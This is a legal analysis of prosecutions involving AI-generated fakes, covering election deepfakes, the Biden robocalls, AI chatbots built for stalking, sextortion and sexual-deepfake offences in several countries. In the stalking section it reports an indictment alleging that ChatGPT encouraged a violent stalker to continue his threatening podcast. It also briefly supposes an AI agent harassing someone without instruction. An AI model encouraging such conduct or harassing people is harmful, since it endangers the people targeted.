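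The alleged fakes differ in ways that matter to a forgery charge. One post announced an endorsement by the Queens Jewish Alliance and used the group's real logo on a plausible endorsement sheet. Another showed an invented New York Post story saying that Robert Holden, a Democratic council member, had crossed party lines to support Rinaldi. If the allegations are true, both items fit the offence closely, because each is written matter that purports to come from an organisation that did not make it.

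The pictures are harder to treat as forgeries. The Holden story came with a photograph of the two men shaking hands, for which the user had allegedly told an AI platform to "face swap the man on the left". That photograph can at least count as part of the forged article. Other images showed Rinaldi's opponent, Lynn Schulman, in a shirt reading "Hot Girls for Zohran", a reference to the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. These falsely depict what Schulman wore but do not purport to be her work, and the printing on the shirt does not change that. Prosecutors also allege that Rinaldi posted AI-generated videos of endorsements from a police precinct and an elementary school. Those videos do purport to come from someone who did not make them, but a court would have to treat a video as the equivalent of writing.

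Third-degree forgery suits a case without financial gain because an intent to deceive is enough. But the district attorney, Melinda Katz, described the wrong as a deliberate effort to mislead voters, which is not an element of forgery. New York does have a 2024 law on deepfakes in campaign material, which, according to ABC News, requires disclosure and lets targeted candidates ask a court to stop distribution.

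Rinaldi has called the case a free-speech issue and would neither confirm nor deny that he made the posts. In a recorded call cited in the complaint, he allegedly told the head of the Queens Jewish Alliance that he had to use every available tool in fighting the establishment.

### The Biden robocalls

New Hampshire prosecutors have taken one case to a jury under older election offences and another under an AI-specific offence. Both ended in acquittal.

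| Offence | What the prosecution had to prove | Main defence arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Voter suppression (Kramer) | A knowing attempt to prevent or deter someone from voting, based on deceptive or misleading information | The primary was not a real election, and the message told nobody not to vote |
| Impersonation of a candidate (Kramer) | A telephone call in which the caller falsely represents himself as a candidate for office | The message did not name Biden, and he was not a declared candidate |
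| Fraudulent use of deepfakes (Cole) | Knowingly creating, distributing or presenting a deepfake of an identifiable person, for the purpose of embarrassing, harassing or otherwise harming that person | The video was satire or parody, and the legislature did not mean to cover it |

The consultant Steve Kramer never denied arranging the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. He paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording (Ramer, 2025, *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire*). Two days before the January 2024 primary, thousands of voters heard a voice like Biden's use his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and then say, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." According to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, the calls displayed the telephone number of Kathy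 Sullivan, who chaired a political committee urging Democrats to write in Biden's name.

Voters had to write in Biden's name because he was not on the ballot. At his request, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the calendar, and it had threatened not to seat the state's delegates when the state voted early anyway. Kramer's lawyer based much of the defence on that dispute. He called the message Kramer's commentary on the DNC's decision and said Kramer had not regarded the primary as a real election.

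Prosecutors tried to keep this argument from the jury, but Judge Elizabeth Leonard allowed it because it was relevant to Kramer's motive and intent. She also accepted as fact that the state had held its primary as defined by law, though jurors could disagree.

NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* reports that a single trial combined charges from several counties. Kramer faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonation, each carrying up to one year in jail.

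The voter suppression offence, in the New Hampshire General Court's *Bribing; Intimidation; Suppression*, looks well suited to the calls. It expressly covers attempts to induce a person not to vote by giving them information that the offender knows to be misleading, and it does not require that anyone actually stay home. The defence said the message did not tell anyone not to vote, but about half a dozen recipients testified that they had understood it to mean they should not. The prosecution also had evidence that Kramer hid his role by paying through his father's online bank account and inventing a client's name. Kramer said he had wanted to warn the public about AI. That motive does not rule out a knowing attempt to deter voters, but it could have led jurors to doubt that he meant anyone to stay away.

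The impersonation offence fits the case less well. The New Hampshire General Court's *Impersonation of Candidates* applies to a person who places a telephone call and during it "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". This wording dates from 2003 and readily describes a human caller who gives a candidate's name. Kramer neither spoke nor dialled, so the charges alleged that he had acted through his own conduct or another person's. The transcript in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) confirms that the message never names Biden. The argument that it therefore did not represent the speaker as Biden is weak on the ordinary meaning of the words, because a familiar voice using a familiar catchphrase can identify a speaker as clearly as a name does. The argument that Biden was not a candidate in this primary is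 stronger, because extending the offence to a non-candidate would breach the legality principle.

The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts in June 2025. In *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Ramer (2025) writes that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, but this is an inference. The jury gave no reasons, and the two sets of charges may have failed on different points. The reported defences did not depend on AI, since a comedian who imitated Biden and read the same script could have raised all of them.

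New Hampshire's *False Documents, Names or Endorsement*, from 1979, punishes falsely using another person's name in a broadcast or other communication to signify a political endorsement. It can miss a cloned voice, which can convey an endorsement without using any name.

Civil law fit the conduct better. The New Hampshire General Court's *Misrepresenting Origin of Campaign Call* prohibits knowingly misrepresenting where a campaign call comes from, for instance by displaying someone else's number, and a claimant does not have to show that the caller posed as a candidate. The League of Women Voters and three voters sued under this law, a related state law on prerecorded political messages and two federal statutes. Kramer never appeared, so the court treated their factual allegations as conceded and found for them on all four claims without a trial. The magistrate judge noted that Kramer's acquittal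 did not prevent this outcome, because the civil claims rested on different statutes and a lower standard of proof.

The judgment awarded the three voters $7,500 each. According to the League of Women Voters, it also permanently bars Kramer from sending further deceptive AI-generated political calls. The Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million over the false caller ID. Kramer has refused to pay either sum, and told Insurance Journal (2025) that he ignored the lawsuit because he had already been acquitted on 22 counts.

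### The altered police video

New Hampshire's deepfake felony took effect on 1 January 2025, too late to apply to Kramer. The New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* defines a deepfake as any media in which someone has "digitally altered" a person's face, body or voice so that the person appears to say or do something they never said or did. Ordinary editing software, without AI, would be enough. AI matters mainly to an exemption for work that depends substantially on a human mimic and does not rely on AI. Satire and parody are also exempt.

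The title is also misleading because the offence does not require fraud or even an intention to deceive. It depends on what the defendant meant to do to the person in the deepfake, such as embarrass, harass, defame or extort them, or otherwise cause them financial or reputational harm. The charge would therefore be doubtful even for a repeat of the Biden calls, because the prosecution's case against Kramer was that he wanted to keep voters at home, not that he wanted to damage Biden's reputation. A defendant could also argue that a voice generated from only a text prompt and a voice model is not an "altered" voice.

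The first defendant under the new law was Jaxen Cole, a 21-year-old from Gilford who posts motorcycle stunts on social media. On 14 February 2025, a video captioned "You think this cop will be my valentine?" appeared on his accounts, using body-camera footage of John Skehan, a Laconia police officer. The officer is heard asking why Cole had taken off up a hill, then telling him, "Jaxen, you are obviously the best at what you do". The Laconia Daily Sun reported that a grand jury indicted Cole in September 2025 on two felony counts, for creating, distributing and presenting a false audio likeness of the officer.

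Several elements look straightforward on these allegations, since Skehan was identifiable and the voice in the video said things he had not said. The purpose element was more open to dispute. Alexander Smeaton, the prosecutor, said Cole had set out to humiliate and harass an officer "for likes on social media". But the invented speech flatters Cole and accuses Skehan of nothing. Viewers might think it makes an officer look foolish or unprofessional, or they might equally take it as a largely harmless joke.

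Before the trial, Cole's lawyer, Allison Ambrose, told The Laconia Daily Sun that the video was constitutionally protected satire or parody and that the legislature had not intended the law to cover it. Cole rejected a plea offer. A jury found him not guilty in September 2026, as Martin reports in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*.

The verdict does not show which argument persuaded the jurors. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) treats the case as an example of how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated. That explanation fits the statute poorly, because the prosecution had to prove digital alteration, not the use of AI. The police also had the original body-camera footage for comparison. The purpose element and the parody exemption are more plausible reasons for the acquittal, though this is still a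 guess.

### The school principal's recording

Dazhon Darien, athletics director at Pikesville High School near Baltimore, was convicted, but of an offence only distantly related to what he did. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which the school's principal, Eric Eiswert, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks about students and others in the community. Eiswert received threats, and the school district took him off duty while it investigated. The police concluded that Darien had made the recording with AI software in retaliation for Eiswert's inquiry into a payment of school money.

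Police charged Darien with theft, stalking, retaliating against a witness and disrupting school activities. The theft charge concerned the school's money, not the recording. The retaliation charge depended on Eiswert's role as a witness, so police could not have brought it if Darien had simply disliked him. Stalking usually requires a course of conduct, which is hard to find in a single recording. Only the disruption charge fitted the recording easily, and it would apply equally to other disruptions, such as a false fire alarm.

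Maryland's identity fraud statute at the time offered no obvious alternative. It covered people who took on another person's identity to avoid prosecution or to obtain something of value. Darien had presented the recording as evidence of what Eiswert was like, without taking on Eiswert's identity himself.

In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to the disruption charge, a misdemeanour with a maximum of six months in jail. An Alford plea acknowledges the strength of the evidence without admitting guilt. Darien received four months, according to the Associated Press article *Former school athletic director gets 4 months in jail*. Because of the plea, the court did not have to decide whether the more serious charges covered the recording.

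### Impersonation and false depiction without financial gain

Darien's conviction leaves a clear labelling gap. He destroyed a colleague's reputation by faking the colleague's speech, but the name of his offence, which protects the orderly running of schools, reflects none of this. Convictions on the Queens charges would leave a smaller gap, because "forgery" describes a fake endorsement sheet but not its effect on voters.

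In other cases, the gap lies in how the offence is defined. The disruption offence would not have applied if Darien had circulated the recording among Eiswert's neighbours and the school had carried on as usual. Kramer's acquittal is weaker evidence of such a gap, because the wording of the statute allowed his jury to convict him of voter suppression. Cole's acquittal is even weaker evidence, because the legislature had written the offence to cover altered voices and the dispute was about purpose and parody.

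General impersonation statutes can cover non-financial harm without mentioning AI. Since 2011, section 528.5 of the California Penal Code has made it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online or by other electronic means, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The impersonation is credible if another person would reasonably believe that the defendant was the person impersonated. A caller with a cloned voice meets that definition, but Darien would not have, because nobody who heard the recording thought Eiswert had posted it.

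The traditional remedy for false depiction is defamation, which is mainly a civil matter in common-law countries. England abolished criminal libel in 2009. New Hampshire still has a criminal defamation offence, a minor misdemeanour that applies to spreading information the speaker knows is false and knows will expose a person to public hatred, contempt or ridicule. In Germany, knowing defamation carries up to five years in prison under section 187 of the criminal code if committed publicly. A fabricated recording of racist remarks would be a strong case under either law, but words of praise like those in Cole's video would not.

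Article 226-8 of France's criminal code makes it an offence to publish a montage of a person's words or image without their consent, unless the montage is obvious or the publisher discloses it. The offence predates generative AI, and in 2024 the legislature added wording on content generated by algorithms. The prosecution does not have to prove that the publisher wanted money, posed as anyone or intended to harm the person shown. Under a rule like that, the argument over Cole's video would have been about whether viewers could tell that the officer's praise was fake.

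## Harassment, stalking and blackmail carried out with AI

To prove harassment or stalking, the prosecution must show a target, a course of conduct (a series of connected acts) and, in most versions of the offences, fear or distress that the conduct causes or is likely to cause. It does not have to show that anyone believed a cloned voice or a fake photograph. Stalking is harassment by pursuit, such as following, watching or persistently contacting someone. Blackmail needs only one act, a demand backed by a threat.

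### Stalking laws in three countries

One branch of the US federal stalking statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2261A, covers conduct by mail, computer or telephone. According to the official text on GovInfo, the defendant must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate another person, or to put them under surveillance for one of those purposes. A neighbouring section defines a course of conduct as two or more acts showing a continuity of purpose.

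England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 prohibits a course of conduct that amounts to harassment, which includes alarming a person or causing them distress. Since 2012 it has also contained stalking offences and a list of typical acts, such as publishing material that purports to come from the victim. This description fits a fake account or a chatbot that poses as the victim.

Section 238 of the German criminal code has a longer list of stalking acts, which the legislature extended in 2021. The list includes misusing a victim's data to make others contact the victim, and spreading degrading content under the pretence that the victim wrote it.

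| | US § 2261A(2) | England, 1997 Act, s 4A | Germany, s 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Two or more acts | At least two occasions | Repeated acts |
| Effect on the victim | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or substantial emotional distress. An attempt to cause distress, or a likelihood of it, is enough | Fear of violence on at least two occasions, or serious alarm or distress that substantially affects daily life | No actual effect needed, if the acts are capable of significantly impairing the victim's way of life |
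| Mental element | Intent to harass, intimidate or worse | The defendant knew or ought to have known the effect | Intent, which includes accepting a foreseen risk |
| Usual maximum sentence | 5 years | 10 years | 3 years |

In England, sending a single message can also be a communications offence. Under section 181 of the Online Safety Act 2023, it is an offence to send a threat of death or serious harm if the sender intends the recipient to fear that someone will carry it out, or is reckless about whether they will fear this. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The false communications offence in section 179 is much less serious. Sending grossly offensive or indecent messages is still an offence under two older statutes.

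### United States v. Florence

James Florence, an IT professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, spent about 16 years harassing women he knew. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admitted using one victim's name, image and personal details to create at least three AI chatbots on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. If a user asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

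Florence also posted altered nude images of her, her telephone number and a photograph of her driving licence. Strangers then wrote to her, and some threatened to send the images to her colleagues or students unless she produced sexual images for them.

He pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking, all based on emotional distress, and one count of possessing child pornography. According to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025), he had used 62 accounts across dozens of platforms. Judge Richard G. Stearns sentenced him to nine years on 23 July 2025. Because the sentence covers all eight counts, it is impossible to tell from it how much the chatbots affected its length.

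None of the elements depended on AI. Florence was already putting victims' faces on other women's bodies in 2011, and the statute applied to that conduct as readily as to the chatbots. *United States v. Sayer* (2014), decided by the federal appeals court for the same region, was a close equivalent without AI. A man had posted online advertisements in his former girlfriend's name, and strangers came to her house expecting sex. The court upheld his stalking conviction and rejected his free-speech defence. Unlike advertisements, Florence's chatbots could answer each stranger individually without further effort from him.

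### Other uses of AI by stalkers

Ethan Fenwick, a student in England, made chatbots of two women for his own use. Devon and Cornwall Police's *Student stalked staff members and catalogued covert images* describes how he secretly photographed and recorded the women, both staff members at Petroc College, then uploaded the material to an AI website to create the chatbots. He also made sexual deepfakes. Fenwick pleaded guilty to two counts of stalking involving serious alarm or distress, the section 4A offence. In January 2026 Exeter Crown Court gave him a three-year community order with 150 hours of unpaid work, and made lifetime restraining orders to protect both women.

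The chatbots helped to show how obsessed Fenwick was, but the charges did not depend on them. He had kept approaching one of the women after she refused him, and had sent her friend requests from two Instagram accounts. The profile of one included a wish to kidnap both women. FE Week's *Student stalked staff and talked to their deep fakes* reports that one victim felt suicidal and the other was signed off work with anxiety, which is strong evidence of serious distress.

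James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, used AI output directly against his victims. According to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, he had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. He created pornographic videos depicting at least one woman with her father and sent them to her co-workers. He also demanded nude photographs from his victims' mothers, threatening to circulate sexual images of their daughters if they refused. Strahler pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries, which is an offence under a 2025 provision specific to AI. WHIO reported that he was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

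In Pennsylvania, Brett Dadig pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and threats, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). The indictment alleged that he treated ChatGPT as a "therapist" and that its replies encouraged him to continue his threatening podcast, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says*. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reports that he was sentenced to prison in October. ChatGPT's alleged encouragement gave him no defence, since he still intended what he did to the women.

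### A single post

All three stalking laws require repeated conduct, but one convincing fake can do more harm than dozens of abusive messages. A stalking charge was therefore a poor fit for Dazhon Darien's single fake recording of his school's principal.

Prosecutors have some ways around the requirement of repeated conduct. In the United States, they could argue that opening a fake account and then posting from it are two acts with one purpose. In England, a judge in a civil case, *Law Society v Kordowski* (2011), accepted that leaving material on a website can be a course of conduct if the publisher knows that it will come to the victim's attention more than once and cause distress each time. A criminal court could adopt that reasoning, but treating one upload as two occasions is somewhat hard to reconcile with the legality principle.

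The English communications offences do not depend on the number of acts, but they have other limits. Suppose a man posts one fabricated recording in which a neighbour seems to admit abusing a child. The recording contains no threat, so section 181 does not apply. Section 179 protects only the likely audience, so if he posted it in a closed group that she could not see, intending only to turn the other members against her, he may have committed neither offence.

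### Material the victim never receives

Florence was convicted even though he aimed many of his posts at strangers. Section 2261A requires the defendant to use a communication service in a way that causes distress, or is likely to, but it does not require him to contact the victim. Under English law, publishing material about a person can also be an act of stalking.

US courts are more cautious when the material resembles public comment. In *United States v. Cassidy* (2011), a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a stalking charge based on thousands of tweets and other posts about a Buddhist leader. The judge reasoned that the leader could avoid the posts by not reading them, unlike telephone calls to her home. This protection does not extend to every blog. *Blogger Gets 20 Years For Cyberstalking Connecticut Judges* (Keller, 2026) reports a 20-year sentence for posts about three judges that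 prosecutors described as criminal threats. The blogger maintains that the First Amendment protects him.

Prosecutors may also choose an offence that does not depend on the victim's reaction. 2KBW's *Defendant jailed for sharing hundreds of doctored intimate images of women* (2026), an account from the prosecuting barrister's chambers, reports that Ethan Orchard posted on a website fake nudes of three women he knew and urged others to harass one of them. He pleaded guilty to three counts of sharing intimate images and one of encouraging an offence, charges that applied whether or not he had used AI, and received 40 months in prison.

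Harassment law is harder to apply to material kept private. If Fenwick had only talked to his chatbots at home, the women would have had nothing to fear or be distressed by until the police told them. A prosecutor could then rely on their distress, but would have to show that he ought to have foreseen it. Under the US statute, intent would be difficult to prove, because someone who builds a secret chatbot for his own gratification may not mean to harass anyone. Secretly recording the voices and taking the photographs is a stronger basis for a stalking charge, since the English list of stalking behaviours includes watching or spying on a person.

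### One instruction and thousands of messages

Suppose a man tells an AI agent to send his former partner a message every ten minutes for a month, each from a new account and in different words. She receives more than 4,000 messages, but he could argue that he acted only once because he typed a single instruction.

Courts should reject that argument. The agent is his tool, and he intended the whole series. The US definition refers to acts and the English one to occasions, but neither requires the defendant to send each message himself. In *Kelly v DPP* (2002), the English High Court held that three abusive calls within five minutes could be a course of conduct, even though the victim listened to all three voicemails in one sitting. The decision suggests that the number of communications matters more than how many times the victim was disturbed. It helps prosecutors less if the agent sends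 every message in the same second, because that looks like one occasion.

How harassment offences apply to repeated calls by AI agents appears to be untested, but courts routinely deal with similar volumes. *Man jailed for stalking after making 10,000 calls to woman* (Haines, 2026) reports that Zohaib Mehmood was jailed for two years after making the calls in just under two months. He admitted stalking and other offences, including threatening to share intimate images. The woman's experience would have been much the same if software had dialled the numbers. One US telephone harassment offence, 47 U.S.C. § 223, already covers a person who "makes or causes" someone's telephone to ring repeatedly with intent to harass.

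A public chatbot is a harder case. Florence made at least three, but another offender might make one and leave it online. If it gave a woman's address to 200 strangers, he would have created it only once and might never know what it told them. A court could treat the chatbot as a single post with many readers, or treat each conversation as a separate act by the offender. The second view is more persuasive, because he built the chatbot to give each visitor a new reply. If an AI agent began harassing someone without being instructed to, the difficulty would instead be the mental element of the offence.

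### Counterman v. Colorado and threats written by AI

In the US, the First Amendment limits prosecutions for threats to "true threats", meaning serious statements that the speaker intends to commit unlawful violence. The defendant in *Counterman v. Colorado* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2023) had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, creating a new account whenever she blocked him. Some were banal, and others told her to die. Colorado convicted him of stalking, and the prosecution had to show only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

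The Court set aside the judgment. It held that the prosecution must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the defendant consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view his messages as threatening violence. It set this standard so that people would not avoid lawful speech for fear that a jury might misread it. Under English stalking law, by contrast, it is enough that the defendant ought to have known the effect of his conduct.

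If a man asks an AI agent to keep contacting a woman and it sends a death threat that he never reads, the threat may terrify her, but the prosecution would still have to prove that he knew the agent might threaten her and ignored that risk. Earlier threats in the agent's message log would be good evidence if he had seen them. A fake video of the woman being killed depicts violence without stating that anyone intends it, so a jury would need the surrounding messages to decide whether it was a threat.

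*Counterman* has less effect on stalking cases that do not depend on threats. In a separate opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor stressed that the defendant had combined threatening statements with repeated, unwanted contact. In her view, such cases raise fewer free-speech concerns than prosecutions for a single statement. The federal stalking statute already requires intent, a stricter standard than recklessness, and Florence's convictions rested on distress. But intent to annoy may not be enough, because in *United States v. Yung* (2022) a federal appeals court read the statute's intent requirement narrowly to avoid punishing protected speech.

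### A threat to publish a false image

Sextortion means using sexual images to force someone to pay, provide more images or do something else. Deepfakes let offenders threaten people who have never taken an intimate photograph. *Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that the law deals with this unevenly because it was built around genuine images, publication and repeated conduct. It identifies the wrong as "coercion through falsity", in which the victim changes her behaviour because others might believe the fake. The harm begins with the threat, even if the offender never publishes anything.

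Blackmail fits this description well when the offender wants money. Section 21 of England's Theft Act 1968 punishes an unwarranted demand with menaces, made with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. According to the study, it makes no difference whether the threatened allegation is true. The offender does not have to repeat the demand or carry out the threat. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

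Other demands can fall outside the blackmail offence, because the Theft Act limits gain and loss to money or other property. A man who threatens to release a fake nude unless a politician resigns may intend neither. German law covers more of these cases because it has a general offence of coercion as well as extortion, which protects property. The US extortion offence in 18 U.S.C. § 875(d) covers threats to a person's reputation made to obtain money or any other "thing of value". In *United States v. Petrovic* (2012), a federal appeals court held that this could include a sexual relationship.

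The gap in England is narrower than the general argument of *Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* implies. The paper itself acknowledges that threatening to share an intimate deepfake is now an offence in England and Wales. One threat is enough, and the prosecution does not have to prove that the threat came with a demand or that the image exists. If the victim performs a sexual act because of the threat, more serious sexual offences may apply. The main gap left in the politician's case is therefore how the offence is labelled. The threat offence carries at most two years in prison, and its name does not reflect the attempt to force her from office.

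The study's stronger evidence comes from Northern Ireland, where a pornographic deepfake of Cara Hunter, a member of the Assembly, circulated during an election campaign. Police investigated under laws on disclosing private sexual images and on harassment, but three years later there was still a proof gap because they had not identified the perpetrator. Northern Ireland also lacked a specific offence of creating sexual deepfakes, and the government's proposals for one required proof of a motive, such as causing distress or obtaining sexual gratification. The Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission objected that motives are often mixed or hard to prove.

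The study proposes a basic offence of intentionally creating, altering, sharing or threatening to share a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person, whatever the motive. The offence would also cover possessing one with a view to sharing it. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant was at fault about the lack of consent. There would be more serious versions for extortion, coercive control, repeated targeting and child victims. The study's introduction calls for strict liability, which would remove the need to prove fault on some element of the offence, but its detailed proposal rejects this as unfair for an offence that can lead to prison. In England and Wales the new offence would add less than the study suggests, because Parliament had already legislated in 2025 against creating such images.

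Two further proposals would let courts make urgent protective orders against creating or sharing the images, with criminal penalties for breach, and require platforms to respond to threats before anyone posted an image. These measures would help a victim more if she knows who is threatening her than if the threats come from an anonymous account.

### Where harassment law stops

Existing offences fit a sustained campaign against a particular person, whether the offender uses AI to make images, impersonate the victim or send messages. They fit less well when AI lets someone do in one act what used to take many. A single non-sexual fake that contains no threat and never reaches the person it depicts can destroy a reputation without meeting the definition of harassment, stalking or blackmail.

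Removing the repetition requirement would close part of that gap, but it would also make many one-off insults and quarrels criminal. A narrower reform would criminalise a single serious fabrication if the offender knows it will cause grave harm to the person it depicts, even if that person never sees it. Making a chatbot for private use would still fall outside this offence. It may cause no harm until someone discovers the chatbot, and punishing it would require a different justification from the one behind harassment law.

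## Sexual deepfakes of adults and the definition of an intimate image

Intimate-image offences cover sharing sexual or nude images of someone without their consent, and in some places making them. They require no course of conduct, so a single upload can be enough. Many legislatures wrote them with genuine photographs in mind, such as those leaked by former partners. Whether they also cover deepfakes often depends on a few words in the definition of an intimate image.

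Sexual fakes were among the first uses of deepfake technology. *Strafbaarstelling van seksuele deepfakes* (Goudsmit Samaritter, Aksay and Oerlemans, 2023) traces them to 2017, when people began putting celebrities' faces on the bodies of porn actresses. Anyone with a photograph online can now be a victim.

Suppose a man takes pictures of an adult colleague from social media and uses software to put her face on the performer in a pornographic video. The result looks real. He keeps it for a month and then posts it on a public website to entertain other users, not caring whether it humiliates her. She has not agreed to any of this and is distressed when she finds out.

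| Law | Making the video | Posting the video |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Offence, up to 1 year | Offence, up to 2 years |
| Ireland | Probably no offence | Offence, up to 7 years |
| England until January 2024 | No offence | Outside the intimate-image offence |
| England since February 2026 | Offence, up to 6 months | Offence, up to 6 months, or 2 years with certain motives |
| Hong Kong | No specific offence | Offence, up to 5 years |
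| Canada until July 2026 | No offence | Outside the intimate-image offence |
| Canada since July 2026 | No offence | Offence, up to 10 years |
| United States (federal) | No offence | Offence, up to 2 years |
| South Korea since October 2024 | Offence, up to 7 years | Offence, up to 7 years |
| Germany, older offences | Probably no offence | Minor image-rights offence, up to 1 year; more serious offences disputed |

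### The Amsterdam judgment

A Dutch court decided a very similar case on 2 November 2023 (ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2023:6923). The Dutch government describes it in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of National Responses to the CDPC-AICL Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In October 2021 the television presenter Welmoed Sijtsma learned that a pornographic video with her face on an actress's body was circulating online. She made a documentary about it, and investigators working on the film traced the poster's IP address. The police used the address to find a suspect, who admitted making and posting the video.

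Prosecutors charged him under Article 139h of the Dutch criminal code, which came into force in 2020 and did not mention deepfakes. The first count was that he had intentionally and unlawfully made an image "of a sexual nature" of a person. Much of this was easy to prove. He had chosen a pornographic clip, collected pictures of Sijtsma and used special software to combine them, and he knew that she had not consented.

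The court still had to decide whether the result was a sexual image of her. It considered the article's purpose, which is to prevent people from making sexual images of someone against that person's will and to keep such images private if disclosure could harm the person. It reasoned that a deepfake that people can barely tell from a real recording invades privacy about as much as a real recording does. A deepfake therefore falls within the article if an average, reasonable viewer who does not know it is fake could at first glance believe it is real. The judges noticed inconsistencies when they watched the video, but they already knew it was a deepfake. They concluded that a viewer without that knowledge would take the woman in the video for Sijtsma.

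The defendant had put text on the video saying it was a deepfake. The court held that this made no difference because the crime was making the images, so he would have been guilty even if he had never shared the video.

The second count was that he had published the video knowing that publication could harm her. He said he "did not think about it". The court found that he had consciously accepted a considerable risk of harm, because the video was explicit pornography. It also relied on the fact that he soon regretted the post, tried to remove it and, when that failed, set a very high price to discourage downloads. Regret is weak evidence of what someone knew earlier, but the nature of the material was probably enough to support the finding without it.

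The court's answer on the label is convincing for the first count, because a person can complete the offence of making an image before anyone sees it. It is less convincing for the second count, because the court gave "image of a sexual nature" the same meaning in both, and that meaning depends on what a viewer would believe. A viewer who reads the word "deepfake" on the screen may not believe that the video is real. One reply is that another user can crop out the label. Another is that a person can feel sexually exposed by a video that everyone knows is fake, but if that is enough, it is hard to see why the video has to look real at all.

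### The Amsterdam reading and the legality principle

The conviction complied with the legality principle only if Article 139h clearly covered the video when the defendant made it, sometime between November 2020 and October 2021. In *Deepfake pornografie*, the legal scholar Goudsmit Samaritter (2024) supports the judgment but thinks the law was unclear until the court ruled. Neither Article 139h nor its drafting history mentioned deepfakes, and the police often advised victims to report criminal defamation instead. She thinks defamation is the wrong label because it treats appearing naked as something shameful that the offender has accused the victim of doing.

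The law may have been clearer than she suggests. On 4 March 2021, partway through the period covered by the Amsterdam charges, a court in The Hague convicted someone under the same article for making a sexual deepfake. A minister cited that conviction in a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The answer was given in November 2022, too late to warn the Amsterdam defendant.

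The wording also supports the court's reading, since the Dutch word *afbeelding* means a picture or depiction and is not limited to photographs. The requirement that a fake look real is not in the text, but it narrows the offence in defendants' favour.

The best argument for the defence is that, under the words "of a person", the image was of the actress, because the naked body was hers. Goudsmit Samaritter replies that people do not separate a lifelike image from the person it shows. Someone who sees an acquaintance on television says "I saw you on TV", not "I saw a representation of you". Ordinary usage supports her, since a portrait of a king is an image of the king even if someone else posed for the body.

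The judgment therefore stays within the possible meaning of the words, unlike the attempt to treat Prestel's momentary memory as a forged document. But it is a first-instance decision, and a higher court could disagree. The offence is now Article 254ba, and the Dutch government told the Council of Europe that it had no plans to change the law on sexual deepfakes.

### Two Canadian acquittals

Canadian judges reached the opposite result under different wording. The old section 162.1 of the Criminal Code defined an intimate image as "a visual recording of a person" in which "the person is nude", is exposing certain parts of the body or is engaged in explicit sexual activity. The person also had to have a reasonable expectation of privacy both at the time of the recording and when the defendant shared it.

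CP24's *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife* (2025) confirms the outcome of the first case, *R v NK*. A man stood trial in Burlington, Ontario, over photographs of his wife shared with a stranger on Snapchat. One showed her head on another woman's naked body. Justice Brian Puddington called the conduct "morally reprehensible and, frankly, obscene" but acquitted the man because the body was not hers. A second picture, in which she wore a bra, did not show enough nudity to meet the definition of an intimate image.

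In *R v MSK* (2026), a Provincial Court of Nova Scotia case, a man had used nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs into false nudes, on social media pictures of women he knew from high school. He sent the results to some of the women and to other people. Judge Bronwyn Duffy accepted that the women could reasonably expect nobody to misuse their pictures this way, but she had more difficulty with the word "recording".

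The prosecution had a respectable argument. To help the offence keep up with technological change, an Ontario appeal court had already held that a live FaceTime call was a visual recording, even though nobody had saved it. A government working group had warned in 2013 that a narrow definition would give people who altered images an easy defence. The legal scholar Robert Diab argued that a man should not escape liability by doctoring a nude photograph of his partner and then saying it no longer shows her body.

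Judge Duffy nevertheless acquitted, partly because the Code's definition of child pornography used the broader phrase "visual representation", which suggested that "recording" meant something narrower. She also relied on fair notice and on several later bills in which legislators had tried to extend the law to deepfakes. The bills are the weakest of these reasons, because legislators sometimes amend a law only to remove doubt. The wording is a stronger reason, because a FaceTime call transmits what a camera captures, and no camera had ever captured these women naked.

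The defendant was still punished, because he had already pleaded guilty to criminal harassment and sending an obscene picture. The man in my example about the colleague would be harder to convict of harassment, because he posted one video and did not contact her.

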